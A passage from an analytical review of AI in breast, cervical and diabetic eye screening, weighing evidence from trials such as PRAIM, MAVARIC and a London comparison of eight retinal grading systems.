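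Eisemann and colleagues also reran their statistical model with a placebo in place of the AI, to check for an effect where there should be none. Detection differed by 0.8%, which they take as a sign that no bias remains. But the confidence interval ran from a 10% fall to a 12% rise, so the check cannot rule out a moderate bias. In the raw data, among examinations without the normal tag, the AI rated 3.7% of those in the AI group as highly suspicious, against 3.3% in the control group. This is a small hint of bias, since the AI group may have contained slightly more obvious cancers and the statistical model does not adjust for the AI's score directly.

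Overall, PRAIM gives fairly good evidence that radiologists using AI found more cancers, and weaker evidence that they did so without more recalls.

### The 204 cancers credited to the safety net

| Step, AI group only | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI score above the safety-net threshold | 3,959 |
| Radiologist judged the examination normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 |
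| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the alerts, although accepting one meant reversing a decision they had just made. The consensus radiologists in Stockholm accepted a far smaller proportion of AI-only flags, probably mostly because the AI there had a lower threshold and flagged nearly four times as large a share of mammograms.

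Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would have been missed without the alerts, but this can only be true where the other radiologist had also judged the mammogram normal. In the Dutch study of double reading, the first reader alone would have missed 12% of the cancers that two readers found, and 204 is also 12% of the 1,679 cancers in PRAIM's AI group. The second radiologist may well have caught many of them without the alert. But the adjusted gain of one cancer per 1,000 women is about 260 cancers across the AI group, and the alerts are the most obvious source of that gain.

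The alerts led to 337 false-positive recalls, or 1.7 for each of the 204 cancers found. Even if half of those cancers would have been found anyway, there would be about three false positives for each extra cancer, compared with six for second readers in the Dutch study.

Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. Eisemann and colleagues plan to check the women involved after two to three years, which should show whether the radiologists were avoiding false alarms or dismissing real cancers, as some of the London arbitrators did.

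### In situ cancers and the normal tag

In situ cancers make up more than half of PRAIM's gain in cancer detection, a larger share than in MASAI, so overdiagnosis is a bigger worry in PRAIM. Detection of in situ cancers rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while detection of invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, which could be chance. The AI group also had 29% fewer of the most aggressive (grade 3) invasive cancers. It is hard to see how alerts could cause this. Chance or missing records may explain it, since the grade was missing for 5% of invasive cancers in the AI group and 2% in the control group.

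The normal tag seems to have been accurate. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 normal-tagged examinations, or 0.13 per 1,000. They recalled 1,905 of these women, about 95 for each cancer found. In the control group, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had rated as normal, or 0.23 per 1,000. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in 15. The gap is consistent with the results from Córdoba, where radiologists seemed to find fewer cancers in images when they knew the AI had rated them as low risk. Yet radiologists in PRAIM's AI group recalled slightly more of these women than those in the control group (1.2% against 1.1%), so they were not simply accepting the AI's rating.

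Radiologists in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on normal-tagged examinations, 30 seconds on those without a tag or alert and 99 seconds on those where the safety net was triggered. The researchers could not time the control group, so PRAIM does not show how much time AI saves. They calculated that if no one read the normal-tagged examinations, readings would fall by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while detection would still be 16.7% higher than in the control group. That calculation subtracts only the 20 cancers that radiologists found despite the tag. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36. Vara's *PRAIM* presents this scenario as a practical option for programmes short of radiologists, and the company says its software is in 40% of Germany's screening centres.

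### The Copenhagen rollout

Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, instead introduced AI for everyone at once. Procurement and installation took three months, according to Ilse Vejborg, the head of the region's programme. In *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening in Capital Region*, Vejborg (2026) says the main goal was to reduce radiologists' workload while keeping quality stable.

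Since 18 November 2021, the region has used Transpara, the product tested in MASAI and AITIC, as follows:

1. The AI scores each mammogram on a scale up to 10.
2. One senior radiologist reads each low-scoring mammogram. The limit was a score of 5 until May 2022 and has been 7 since.
3. Two radiologists independently read all the others, with the AI's marks available to both.
4. If the readers disagree, they discuss the case or bring in a third radiologist. University of Copenhagen's *AI successfully helps detecting more breast cancers around Danish capital* adds that radiologists also settle disagreements between a reader and the AI.

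No score leads to automatic recall. The rule is more cautious than MASAI's and saves less work.

In *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues compared women screened in the 13 months before the change with those screened in the 11 months after it. The two in situ percentages are calculated from their counts.

| | Before AI | With AI |
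|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Women recalled | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| False positives | 2.39% | 1.63% |
| Cancers per 100 recalls | 22.6 | 33.6 |
| Invasive cancers of 1 cm or less | 36.6% | 44.9% |
| Cancers that were in situ | 15.1% | 20.4% |
| Median time since previous screen | 845 days | 993 days |

Radiologists made 33.5% fewer readings, and recalls fell by 20.5%. Screening in the region found about one more cancer per 1,000 women, and roughly half of the additional cancers were in situ.

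Some of the 20.5% fall in recalls was probably a return to normal, though the AI may still have helped. Vejborg's slides give a recall rate of 2.5% for the region's previous screening round, from July 2018 to September 2020. The 3.09% just before AI was therefore unusually high, and the 2.46% with AI was about the same as in the earlier round. After the limit for single reading rose to 7, the rate fell further, to 2.29%.

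Vejborg estimates that assessing one recalled woman takes as much work as 30 to 50 single readings, so avoiding recalls also reduces workload. Measured against the 3.09% rate, AI avoided about 370 recalls, equivalent to 11,000 to 18,000 readings on top of the 39,000 it saved directly. Against 2.5%, it avoided about 26, equivalent to around 1,000 readings.

The rise in detection has a rival explanation as well. Women in the AI period had waited about five months longer since their previous screen, so more tumours had time to grow. Vejborg's slides break detection down by the length of the wait:

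| Time since previous screen | Cancers per 1,000, before AI | Cancers per 1,000, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00–2.33 years | 7.3 | 10.3 |
| 2.33–2.66 years | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| 2.66–3.00 years | 6.6 | 7.7 |

Detection was higher with AI in every waiting-time group, though the difference is statistically significant only in the middle one, so the longer wait does not seem to explain the whole rise. But with AI, detection was highest among the women who had waited least, whereas tumour growth would make it highest among those who had waited longest. The programme gave priority to women who had already had breast cancer, so the few women with short waits in the AI period may have been at higher risk than those in the same group before AI. The gain was smallest in the group that waited longest, which seems to include most of the women in the AI period.

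Up to the end of 2022, radiologists reading low-scoring mammograms alone recalled 215 of 53,438 women, 14 of whom had cancer. That is 0.26 cancers per 1,000 women, or one for about every 3,800 readings, which is close to the figure for low-scoring examinations in AITIC. All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the previous mammogram, which the radiologist could see but the AI could not. This is a reason to keep a human reader for these images, at least until the AI can compare them with earlier ones.

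### What the Danish simulations predicted

The region decided to use AI after a simulation on 114,421 stored examinations from 2014 and 2015. Vejborg summarises two versions. In the first, the AI replaced all radiologists at a threshold that matched their sensitivity, and it produced 5,825 false positives, compared with their 2,107. In the second, the AI alone cleared mammograms scoring below 5, automatically recalled women with the highest scores, and left the rest to two radiologists. Sensitivity was 69.7%, compared with 70.8% for the radiologists alone, and false positives fell by 25%.

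The region deployed neither version. It still had a radiologist read the low-scoring mammograms, dropped automatic recall and showed the AI's marks to the two radiologists who read the rest. False positives then fell by 32%, which is close to the prediction, but the two figures are not directly comparable. In the simulation, radiologists never read the low-scoring mammograms and so could not raise false alarms on them, while in practice they read all of them. Part of the later fall also comes from the high initial rate of false positives.

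The simulation predicted no gain in detection, but detection rose by 18%. Like other simulations on stored mammograms, it could not include any effect of the AI's marks on the radiologists. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* simulated several workflows in Aberdeen and notes that simulations also assume that a change in workload does not affect how well people read.

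The Danish Health Authority had recommended a different design, in which AI replaces the first of the two readers if research shows that this works. Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, simulated this design on 257,671 mammograms from the Region of Southern Denmark, also with Transpara. They tested two thresholds, one matching the first reader's sensitivity and the other matching the first reader's specificity.

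| | Two radiologists | AI as first reader, threshold 9.57 | AI as first reader, threshold 9.71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 73.9% | 76.2% | 74.6% |
| Women recalled | 2.7% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| Sent to arbitration | 2.9% | 5.1% | 4.0% |

The AI raised recalls by about a fifth at one threshold but left them unchanged at a threshold 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale. At the higher threshold, it matched two radiologists with half the initial readings.

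The gain in sensitivity at the lower threshold is doubtful. Where the original programme had held no arbitration, Elhakim and colleagues simulated an arbitrator with the same overall accuracy as the real ones. But the real arbitrators had mostly judged cancers that a radiologist had already noticed, while many of the new cases were cancers that only the AI had flagged, and the London arbitrators dismissed most cancers of that kind. RSNA's *AI as a Second Reader in Mammography* describes a later study by the same group, which simulated three ways of adding AI on more than 249,000 mammograms. As of March 2026, the Aberdeen study named only one Danish region, the Capital Region, as a routine user.

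### Beyond the trials, and still short of interval cancers

Routine use covers conditions that trials usually exclude. Unlike MASAI, PRAIM included machines from five manufacturers and radiologists of every level of experience. Vara updated its AI models three times during the study. Detection was still higher with AI in every subgroup by age, breast density and screening round, although several of these differences could be due to chance. A trial that fixed which software each radiologist used would have hidden the switching between viewers. A programme that adopts AI should expect staff to work around a clumsy tool, and to use it most often for cases where they need little help.

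Past experience is another reason to keep monitoring AI after adoption. American clinics used older software, called computer-aided detection, for decades before a large study found that it had not improved accuracy. Amie Lee and Sarah Friedewald, who wrote an editorial on the Danish results, cite this as a reason for scepticism, according to RSNA's *AI Screening Assistance Could Safely Alleviate a Third of Radiologists Mammography Workload*. They also point out that 180 days of follow-up is too short to count missed cancers.

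Unlike the paired studies, both programmes could compare interval cancers. PRAIM is the larger, but if its interval cancer rate were similar to Sweden's, it could reliably detect only a fall of about a fifth or more, and its weighting reduces its power further. If radiologists' reasons for choosing a viewer relate to a woman's risk in ways the tag does not capture, the comparison will also be biased, however long the follow-up. Evidence on deaths will take longer. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* finds no direct evidence so far that AI improves survival.

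EMJ's *AI Enhances Screening Accuracy* (2024) reported that the Danish researchers expected two-year follow-up data in November 2024 and planned to separate the effects of sorting mammograms from those of the AI's marks. In a February 2026 talk, Vejborg still listed interval cancers as the next step. Denmark's quality register does track them, in RKKP's *Dansk Kvalitetsdatabase for Mammografiscreening* (2024). In the national round from 2020 to 2023, interval cancers made up 12.4% of invasive cancers over the first year after screening and 20.6% over the second, almost the same as in the previous round. But those figures combine the Capital Region with the rest of the country, and its screens before November 2021 with those after, so they could easily hide a change caused by AI in one region.

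## AI as first reader of cervical cell samples

A radiologist who reads a mammogram with an AI's help can still see the whole image. On a cervical slide, much of the work is finding the few cells to judge, and since the 1990s manufacturers have built machines to do that search. The machine scans the slide and picks out a small number of places for a person to examine and judge.

When the machine reads the slide first and selects which cells to show, the person cannot notice abnormal cells that it leaves out. The slide then appears to have been read as normal twice, so no disagreement prompts another look.

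Laboratories have kept a person in this process partly because each slide has so many cells. An algorithm that wrongly flagged one normal cell in 1,000 would flag 20 on a slide of 20,000 cells, so almost every healthy woman's slide would have flagged cells. *Clinical-grade autonomous cytopathology through whole-slide edge tomography* describes a system with an area under the curve above 0.99 for single cells, but that does not guarantee good accuracy on whole slides.

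Cervical screening mostly looks for precancer. Pathologists grade abnormal tissue as cervical intraepithelial neoplasia (CIN) 1, 2 or 3, and doctors normally treat grade 2 or worse (CIN2+) to prevent cancer.

### The MAVARIC trial in Manchester

*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) compared machine-selected reading with ordinary reading in a large Manchester laboratory. Both machines are now old, but the trial is still useful because the researchers later checked what the machines had shown the readers.

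One machine, the ThinPrep Imaging System, directed the reader's microscope to 22 fields of view, each a small patch of the slide. The other, FocalPoint, chose 10. A reader who saw anything suspicious in a field searched the whole slide. Slides that seemed normal still got a "rapid review", in which a person scans the whole slide in about 90 seconds. The laboratory also did rapid reviews after ordinary reading.

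Of 72,837 samples taken between 2006 and 2009, the researchers randomly assigned 24,566 to ordinary reading alone and 48,271 to both kinds of reading. When a sample was read both ways, the worse result decided the woman's care. The people doing the ordinary reading did not know whether a slide would also go through a machine. Women with high-grade changes went straight to colposcopy, and those with low-grade changes went if they also had human papillomavirus (HPV).

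The table shows what the two kinds of reading made of the 707 women in the paired group who turned out to have CIN2+.

| | Ordinary reading positive | Ordinary reading negative |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-selected reading positive | 577 | 31 |
| Machine-selected reading negative | 83 | 16 |

Machine-selected reading found 608 lesions and ordinary reading found 660, a ratio of 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). The ratio was 0.95 for CIN3 or worse. As in the paired studies of mammography, most women cleared by both readings had no further tests, so the trial measures only relative sensitivity.

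Kitchener and colleagues set a non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points. Assuming that ordinary reading catches 79% of lesions, an estimate they took from earlier research, the machine-selected pathway's sensitivity was 6.3 points lower, so the trial did not show non-inferiority. The confidence interval corresponds to a loss of roughly 4 to 9 points, which is clear evidence that the pathway was worse, but not that the loss exceeded the margin.

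Ordinary reading also sent more women to colposcopy. The researchers calculated that its higher sensitivity would lead to 250 more colposcopies and find 47 more lesions, or about four false positives for each extra lesion. This ratio is slightly better than the second reader's in the Dutch mammography study.

### What the readers had in front of them

The machines' failure to show abnormal cells accounts for only about a quarter of the misses the team could check. Reviewers re-examined 61 of the 83 slides on which only ordinary reading had found the lesion. In 46, the fields selected by the machine contained abnormal cells, which the reader had passed as normal. In the other 15, the machine had not shown any abnormal cells. The reviewers knew that each woman had a lesion, which makes abnormal cells easier to recognise, so 46 may be a little high.

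A panel then looked at 39 of the 46 to find out why. On nine slides the fields contained few cells, and on seven the abnormal cells were at the edge of a field. The panel found no reason for another nine. Someone reading a whole slide moves across it in overlapping strips, so a cell at the edge of one view appears nearer the middle of the next. Readers of selected fields don't have this overlap, and they can't compare an odd cell with the rest of the slide.

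The readers generally found the selected fields more monotonous, although only five people answered the survey. Kitchener and colleagues suggest that monotony may have reduced vigilance. Inexperience is a less likely cause of the misses, because they were spread evenly over three years.

The time saved depended on how the researchers measured it. Timed with a stopwatch, the first reading of a slide took 1.3 to 1.6 minutes instead of about 5.3. In records that staff kept over several weeks, it took about 3 minutes instead of 6.4 to 7. In those records, total time per slide, including rapid review and checks by senior staff, fell by 43% to 50%. A screener could process 60% to 80% more slides in a day.

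Kitchener and colleagues recommended against adopting the machines because sensitivity was lower and the cost per lesion found was almost the same with or without them. Scotland reached the opposite conclusion. According to Kitchener and colleagues, its trial randomly allocated about 110,000 samples and found high-grade changes in 1.45% of slides with the ThinPrep machine and 1.38% without. The trial counted abnormal slides rather than confirmed lesions, and its result was too imprecise to exclude a loss of sensitivity as large as the one found in Manchester. Scotland has since used the system for more than ten years, and the British Association for Cytopathology's *What can digital cytology offer the laboratories and the UK screening programmes* attributes fewer false negatives and higher productivity to it.

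### "No further review"

FocalPoint also ranked whole slides by how likely they were to be abnormal and labelled the lowest-ranked group "no further review". MAVARIC tested this function separately. The Spanish AITIC trial applied the same idea by leaving low-scored mammograms unread.

| | All ranked slides | Routine screening samples only |
|---|---|---|
| Slides | 20,882 | 17,231 |
| Labelled "no further review" | 4,569 (22%) | 3,740 (22%) |
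| CIN2+ found among all slides | 321 | 222 |
| CIN2+ among "no further review" slides | 10 (3.1%) | 2 (0.9%) |

In routine samples, the machine would have cleared about one woman with CIN2+ for every 1,900 slides. AITIC's AI cleared cancers at almost the same rate, but a missed precancer is less serious than a missed cancer because it usually takes years to become cancer, if it ever does. Rapid review of the cleared slides added almost nothing. Readers questioned 26 of them, and the worst disease found in those women was CIN1.

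Clearing slides therefore looked safer than selecting fields, even though a person still looked at part of every field-selected slide. Most of the known losses occurred during that human review. The two lesions among routine samples are only those that another reading found, and Kitchener and colleagues recommended following the cleared women for three years to look for others.

A Chinese programme later used AI as first reader on a much larger scale. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* (Bao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) covers 0.7 million women. Cytologists examined every slide that the AI called abnormal and a random sample of the rest. The sample makes it possible to estimate how many lesions the AI misses without having cytologists read every slide. If they read 10% of the cleared slides and find five lesions, there are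 probably about 50 among all the cleared slides. Several of the study's researchers worked for organisations linked to the AI's developer. *AI-assisted system improves the work efficiency of cytologists* (Du, Dai and colleagues, 2023) reported that the AI it tested called nearly 70% of test slides negative and that experts had rated none of these as high-grade.

### Thirty seconds per slide

Newer systems use deep learning, in which a neural network learns from labelled examples, and they show cells on a screen instead of steering a microscope. Xue and colleagues tested one in a randomised crossover trial published in 2026. Four cytopathologists with one to three years' experience read slides from 1,920 women at four Chinese centres, reading every slide once with the AI and once with a microscope alone, four weeks apart. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance vs Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology*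 (2026) gives figures for the AI on its own.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope alone | 71.3% | 85.1% | 175 seconds |
| Reader with AI | 85.7% | 86.5% | 31 seconds |
| AI alone | 91.8% | 84.0% | – |

With the AI's help, these inexperienced readers missed half as many abnormal slides. They still missed more than the AI would have alone, so they must have overlooked or rejected some of its correct findings, as the readers in Manchester and the arbitrators in London did. But they also raised fewer false alarms than the AI. The reference standard was a consensus of experts looking at the slides, so the trial would overstate the accuracy of an AI that shared the experts' mistakes, and it cannot show how many biopsy-proven lesions either method found.

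A reader who spends 31 seconds on a slide has not searched it, since even the rapid review in English laboratories took three times as long. The reader saves time by trusting the AI's selection, so the reader's sensitivity is unlikely to exceed the AI's. In *Assessment of Efficacy and Accuracy of Cervical Cytology Screening*, pathologists using the AICyte system took 55 seconds per case over the first 3,000 cases and 13 seconds over the last 6,000. They may have sped up through practice or automation bias, and we cannot tell which from reading times alone.

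The order in which readers see the slide and the AI's findings affects speed and accuracy. In *Deep Learning-Assisted System Improves Practical Effects in Cervical Cytopathology Diagnosis*, Xue (2025) compared four workflows, using 108 cytopathologists and 1,620 stored slides. A "second" AI usually means one that gives its opinion after the reader's own, a "concurrent" AI one that shows its findings during the reading, and a "triage" AI one that sorts slides beforehand.

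| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Median reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66.2% | 72.5% | 200 seconds |
| AI second | +20.2 points | +13.2 points | 235 seconds |
| AI concurrent | +17.3 points | +10.8 points | 53 seconds |
| AI triage | +16.7 points | +22.3 points | 130 seconds |

Sensitivity was highest when people read the slide themselves first, but only by about three points, and this took more than four times as long as concurrent reading, which most readers preferred. The differences between the modes are more informative than the absolute figures, because the Chinese test was very different from routine screening. Without AI, its readers called more than a quarter of normal slides abnormal, while in Manchester only about 5.5% of all slides had a result other than normal.

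*Deep learning enabled liquid-based cytology model for cervical precancer and cancer detection* (2025) includes a stage closer to routine use. The model was trained on slides from 17,397 women and tested on 10,826 more cases. With the AI, reading time fell from 218 to 30 seconds, and junior readers in hospitals raised their sensitivity from 65.7% to 85.7% and their specificity from 73.7% to 84.0%. In organised community screening, the AI alone had a sensitivity of 87.8%, against 85.4% for senior cytopathologists, and a specificity of 83.1%, against their 90.1%.

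The finding that the AI matched senior readers' sensitivity rests on few cases. The two percentages match what 36 and 35 out of 41 abnormal slides would give, and with so few slides the AI could easily be ten points better or worse. The loss of specificity is much more certain, and means about 70 more false alarms for every 1,000 women with normal slides. That would be a heavy burden if every screened woman had a slide.

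### What testing for the virus first does to the slides

All four UK programmes now test for HPV first, so laboratories no longer prepare a slide for most screened women. England screened 3.6 million women by cytology in 2008–09, and its laboratories now read about 480,000 slides a year.

The slides that remain are much more likely to be abnormal. Suppose that 15 women in 1,000 have CIN2+, as in MAVARIC, and that the virus test is positive in 130 of the 1,000, including all 15. The share of slides from women with CIN2+ then rises from 1.5% to about 12%. This changes the case for each use of AI:

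- Clearing slides saves less. If the machine cleared 22% of slides and 0.9% of lesions, as in MAVARIC's routine samples, the number of missed lesions per 1,000 women would stay the same. But it would save about 29 readings instead of 220, so each missed lesion would buy far less time.
- False alarms cost less in total. The community screening AI's extra 70 per 1,000 normal slides would affect about 8 women in every 1,000 screened, instead of nearly 70.
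- Readers expect to find something. Kitchener and colleagues predicted in 2011 that knowing a woman had the virus would make readers call more slides abnormal.

These calculations assume that accuracy carries over from one group to the other, which there is good reason to doubt. Infection itself causes mild changes in cells, so normal slides are harder to clear. *Closing the Automation Gap* tests an AI on samples from HPV-positive women, among whom ordinary cytology had a specificity of only 41.9%. The AI reads slides with a dual stain, which highlights two proteins that seldom appear together in healthy cells. In one study it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 57.8%, compared with 89.9% and 52.6% for people reading the same stain. In another it did better than people on both measures. A system validated mainly on unselected women needs testing again on HPV-positive women before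 a programme relies on it for them.

HPV testing also finds more disease than cytology, but it leads to more follow-up. *Health care policy trial of primary human papillomavirus–based cervical screening in Denmark* followed 178,317 women allocated to one test or the other. With HPV testing, three times as many women screened positive, and 1.4 to 1.7 times as many had CIN2+ detected, depending on how the programme triaged the women who screened positive. The number of colposcopies rose by about two thirds. Much of the value of AI at this stage would come from correctly deciding which women who test positive need a colposcopy.

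### The case for England, and the pilots

IBMS's *Digital cytology in cervical screening* (2026), a position paper from the professional body for UK biomedical scientists, relies heavily on a new model of the English programme by Wilson, Cropper and colleagues. The model compares the microscope with Hologic's Genius system, which scans the slide. The system's AI then picks out the cells that look most relevant and shows them to the reader as a gallery of images.

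| Review and reporting in England | Microscope | Genius |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes per slide | 12.9 | 4.0 |
| Staff hours a year for 479,125 slides | 103,151 | 31,842 |

The saving of 71,309 hours, or 69%, equals about 45 full-time posts at 1,600 hours a year. That would help a short-staffed service. A 2024 survey found 60 vacancies among 426 cytology-related posts in England, Scotland and Wales.

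The model assumes that Genius is as accurate as the microscope and leads to the same referrals. MAVARIC found this assumption to be false for the older machines. Genius may well be better than they were. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* describes an independent test on 890 slides, with sensitivity of 98% or higher and review times of 37 to 77 seconds. But a test of that size includes few serious lesions. The model also leaves out scanning, training and equipment costs, and its result depends most on the assumed reading times.

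Those times may overstate the saving in practice. MAVARIC's staff records showed a saving of about half, less than its stopwatch timings suggested, and a pilot of Genius reported a much smaller gain than the model predicts. University Hospital Monklands in Scotland, the first UK hospital to try the system on HPV-positive slides, raised its capacity by around 25%, according to the trade news site Digital Health. If reading were the only limit on output, a 69% saving would let the same staff handle about three times as many slides. The pilot figure is early, and other laboratory steps probably limited the gain, but they would limit it elsewhere too.

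IBMS wants controlled use in the NHS to begin now, with independent evaluation. The institute has a possible bias, since it produced its 2024 paper on the subject after a roundtable with Hologic, but its proposal is reasonable. Laboratories would record abnormal results, referrals and unreadable slides as well as time. Scotland has approved digital cytology in principle, provided that a validation study shows non-inferiority. The UK's national screening committee has not recommended it for routine use, and UK NSC (2026) asks developers of new cervical tests to show how the tests perform in the population that the NHS screens. Wright (2026), in *Exploring AI in cervical screening*, describes an Irish study that is testing Genius on anonymised samples and assessing whether staff find it comfortable to use. The monotony reported in MAVARIC suggests that staff comfort matters for accuracy too.

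Where there are no readers to replace, the relevant comparison is with no screening. Uppsala University's *AI-supported cervical cancer screening tested in Kenya and Tanzania* (2025) describes a study of 3,000 women at rural hospitals who would not otherwise have been screened. Local staff took and digitised the samples, which were then examined by both the AI and pathologists. An AI that misses a tenth of lesions would be a poor substitute for a Manchester laboratory, but much better than no screening, provided the women it flags can get treatment.

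### Biopsy slides

The last images in the pathway are slides of biopsy tissue. Evidence on AI for biopsy slides from screening is very limited, and far weaker than the evidence from the mammography trials or even MAVARIC. UK approval of "digital pathology" for biopsies from breast, bowel and cervical screening can mislead, because the official guidance, *Digital histopathology in the NHS cancer screening programmes*, covers pathologists reading slides on a screen instead of through a microscope, which does not require AI.

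Results from mammograms and cell samples are a poor guide to how AI would perform on biopsies, because disease is common among women who have biopsies. About half of the biopsied women in the Dutch mammography study had cancer, and 29% of the women in MAVARIC's paired group with a colposcopy result had CIN2+. If an AI cleared the least suspicious fifth of biopsy slides, it would be selecting them from a group with far more disease than if it did the same with mammograms.

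Mistakes would also be harder to notice. Screening studies use the pathologist's diagnosis to decide who had the disease, so a cancer missed on a biopsy slide counts as a false alarm by the earlier readers. A study of AI at this step would need a panel of pathologists, or years of follow-up, to find cases where the AI and the pathologist were both wrong.

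## AI as filter or sole reader in diabetic eye screening

In diabetic eye screening, some people have been getting their results without anyone looking at their images for more than a decade.

Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes causes to the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) describes three stages. In background retinopathy, tiny bulges form in the vessels and may leak, which usually does not affect sight. Pre-proliferative retinopathy involves more bleeding and more widespread damage. In proliferative retinopathy, the eye grows fragile new vessels that bleed easily and can detach the retina. Damage can also reach the macula, the central part of the retina, and blur central vision (maculopathy). Treatment works best before the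 person notices symptoms.

In 2017, about 12% of people with diabetes aged 12 or over in the UK had sight-threatening retinopathy, so the disease is far more common among people screened for it than breast cancer is among people screened for that.

### Grading in stages and the decision to refer

In England, staff widen the pupils with drops and take two photographs of each eye. The worse eye determines what happens next.

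| What graders see | What happens next |
|---|---|
| No retinopathy, or background retinopathy without maculopathy | Another screen in one year, or in two years after two such results in a row |
| Low-risk pre-proliferative retinopathy, low-risk maculopathy, or treated and stable proliferative retinopathy | New photographs every three to six months |
| Active proliferative retinopathy or higher-risk maculopathy | Hospital eye service |
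| Photographs too poor to grade | Examination with a slit lamp, a microscope with a bright light |

English graders call maculopathy and any retinopathy beyond the background stage "referable". A primary grader looks at every set of photographs. A secondary grader checks the sets with signs of disease and a random 10% of the normal ones, and an arbitration grader settles disagreements. About 90% of the normal sets therefore get only one human reader. An AI filter would replace that reader, whereas an AI second reader in breast screening replaces one of two.

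Accurate grading only helps people who attend screening. England offered screening to 1.49 million people in 2020/21, the first year of the covid pandemic, and 67.9% attended. ADA Meeting News' *Specialists explain how to maximize impact of AI-enabled diabetes-related retinopathy screening* gives rates of about 66% in the United States, 51% in Asia and 36% in Africa. Programmes that use AI as a filter mostly want it to make grading cheaper where people already come for screening, while clinics that use it as the only reader mostly want it to bring the test to places where people already are.

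### Scotland's filter

Scotland introduced automated grading in 2012, according to WHO's *Scotland, United Kingdom*. The software, iGradingM, clears about 40% of patients, who are invited back in one or two years. People grade the rest, in up to three stages.

The software separates people with gradable photographs and no retinopathy from everyone else. This gives it a margin of safety, because it is meant to flag even background retinopathy, which would not lead to a referral. The UK committee's reviewers found it less sensitive than human graders for retinopathy of any grade. The number of serious cases among the misses matters most, because someone with mild changes would only have been invited back anyway.

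iGradingM uses an older kind of machine learning. Fleming, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme*, developed a possible successor using the programme's own images and grades. It would leave about 44% of screening episodes for people to grade, with a sensitivity of 96.6%, according to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

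### Eight systems on the same London photographs

Most evaluations test one product on one set of images, which makes products hard to compare. In *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited 25 manufacturers to submit software, and eight accepted. The researchers ran all eight products on 1.2 million photographs from 202,886 screening episodes in north-east London in 2021 and 2022. No manufacturer had trained its software on these images or could see the human grades.

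| System | Referable disease flagged | Proliferative retinopathy flagged | People with no retinopathy flagged | Episodes left for people to grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
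| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

The systems that remove the most grading work generally miss the most disease, but the trade-off is uneven. NEC caught about 120 more referable cases than EyeArt but left about 50,000 more episodes for people to grade, or roughly 400 for each extra case. EyeArt caught far more referable cases than DRISTi and left slightly less work.

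MONA missed about 3,900 referable cases, 97% of which were background retinopathy with maculopathy. Some of these may not have been real misses, because photographs are flat and graders have to infer swelling of the macula from signs such as fatty deposits. In a Hong Kong trial described below, most people whose photographs suggested macular swelling did not have it.

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems did as well as or better than primary human graders on the more serious grades. This depends on how they count the graders' successes. Primary graders called 95.8% of proliferative cases referable, the same share as the weakest system flagged. But primary graders send photographs with any retinopathy on for a second look, and by that measure they caught 98.4%, which only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi exceeded. The 98.4% is slightly too high, because a case that the primary grader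 wrongly cleared usually kept that grade as its final one.

The misses that would do the most harm were rare. Among 18,887 referable cases with good eyesight, the systems cleared between 5 and 24 that needed an urgent referral, depending on the system. Sensitivity for serious disease usually varied by less than two percentage points between groups defined by ethnicity, sex or deprivation. It varied more with age, and human graders showed the same pattern, recognising 99% of active proliferative cases as referable in people under 30 but 92% in people aged 75 or over.

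### The official position in England

The UK National Screening Committee does not currently recommend automated grading (*UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026), although Scotland has used it for years. The committee's reviewers think some systems are ready for testing in live NHS services. They single out EyeArt, EyeCheckup and NEC, the only three of the eight systems with sensitivity comparable to human graders for referable disease, including across age and ethnic groups. The public consultation on their review closed on 3 August 2026, and the committee will consider the responses before updating its recommendation.

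The reviewers' main reservation is that no study has tested the whole pathway, in which AI grades first, followed by human secondary and arbitration graders. In the two arrangements they describe, the AI either replaces the primary grader and sends its positives straight to secondary graders, or filters the photographs before the primary grader sees them.

Replacing primary graders with AI would move work to the more experienced secondary graders. If the primary graders' first opinions in London matched the final grades, secondary graders would have checked about 75,000 episodes under the present rules. They would have checked about 108,000 with EyeArt as the primary grader and about 153,000 with NEC. Total readings would still have fallen by 61% with EyeArt and 45% with NEC. But secondary graders would see many more normal eyes, and nobody knows how that would affect their judgement. Using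 AI as a filter before the primary graders would avoid this problem but save less work.

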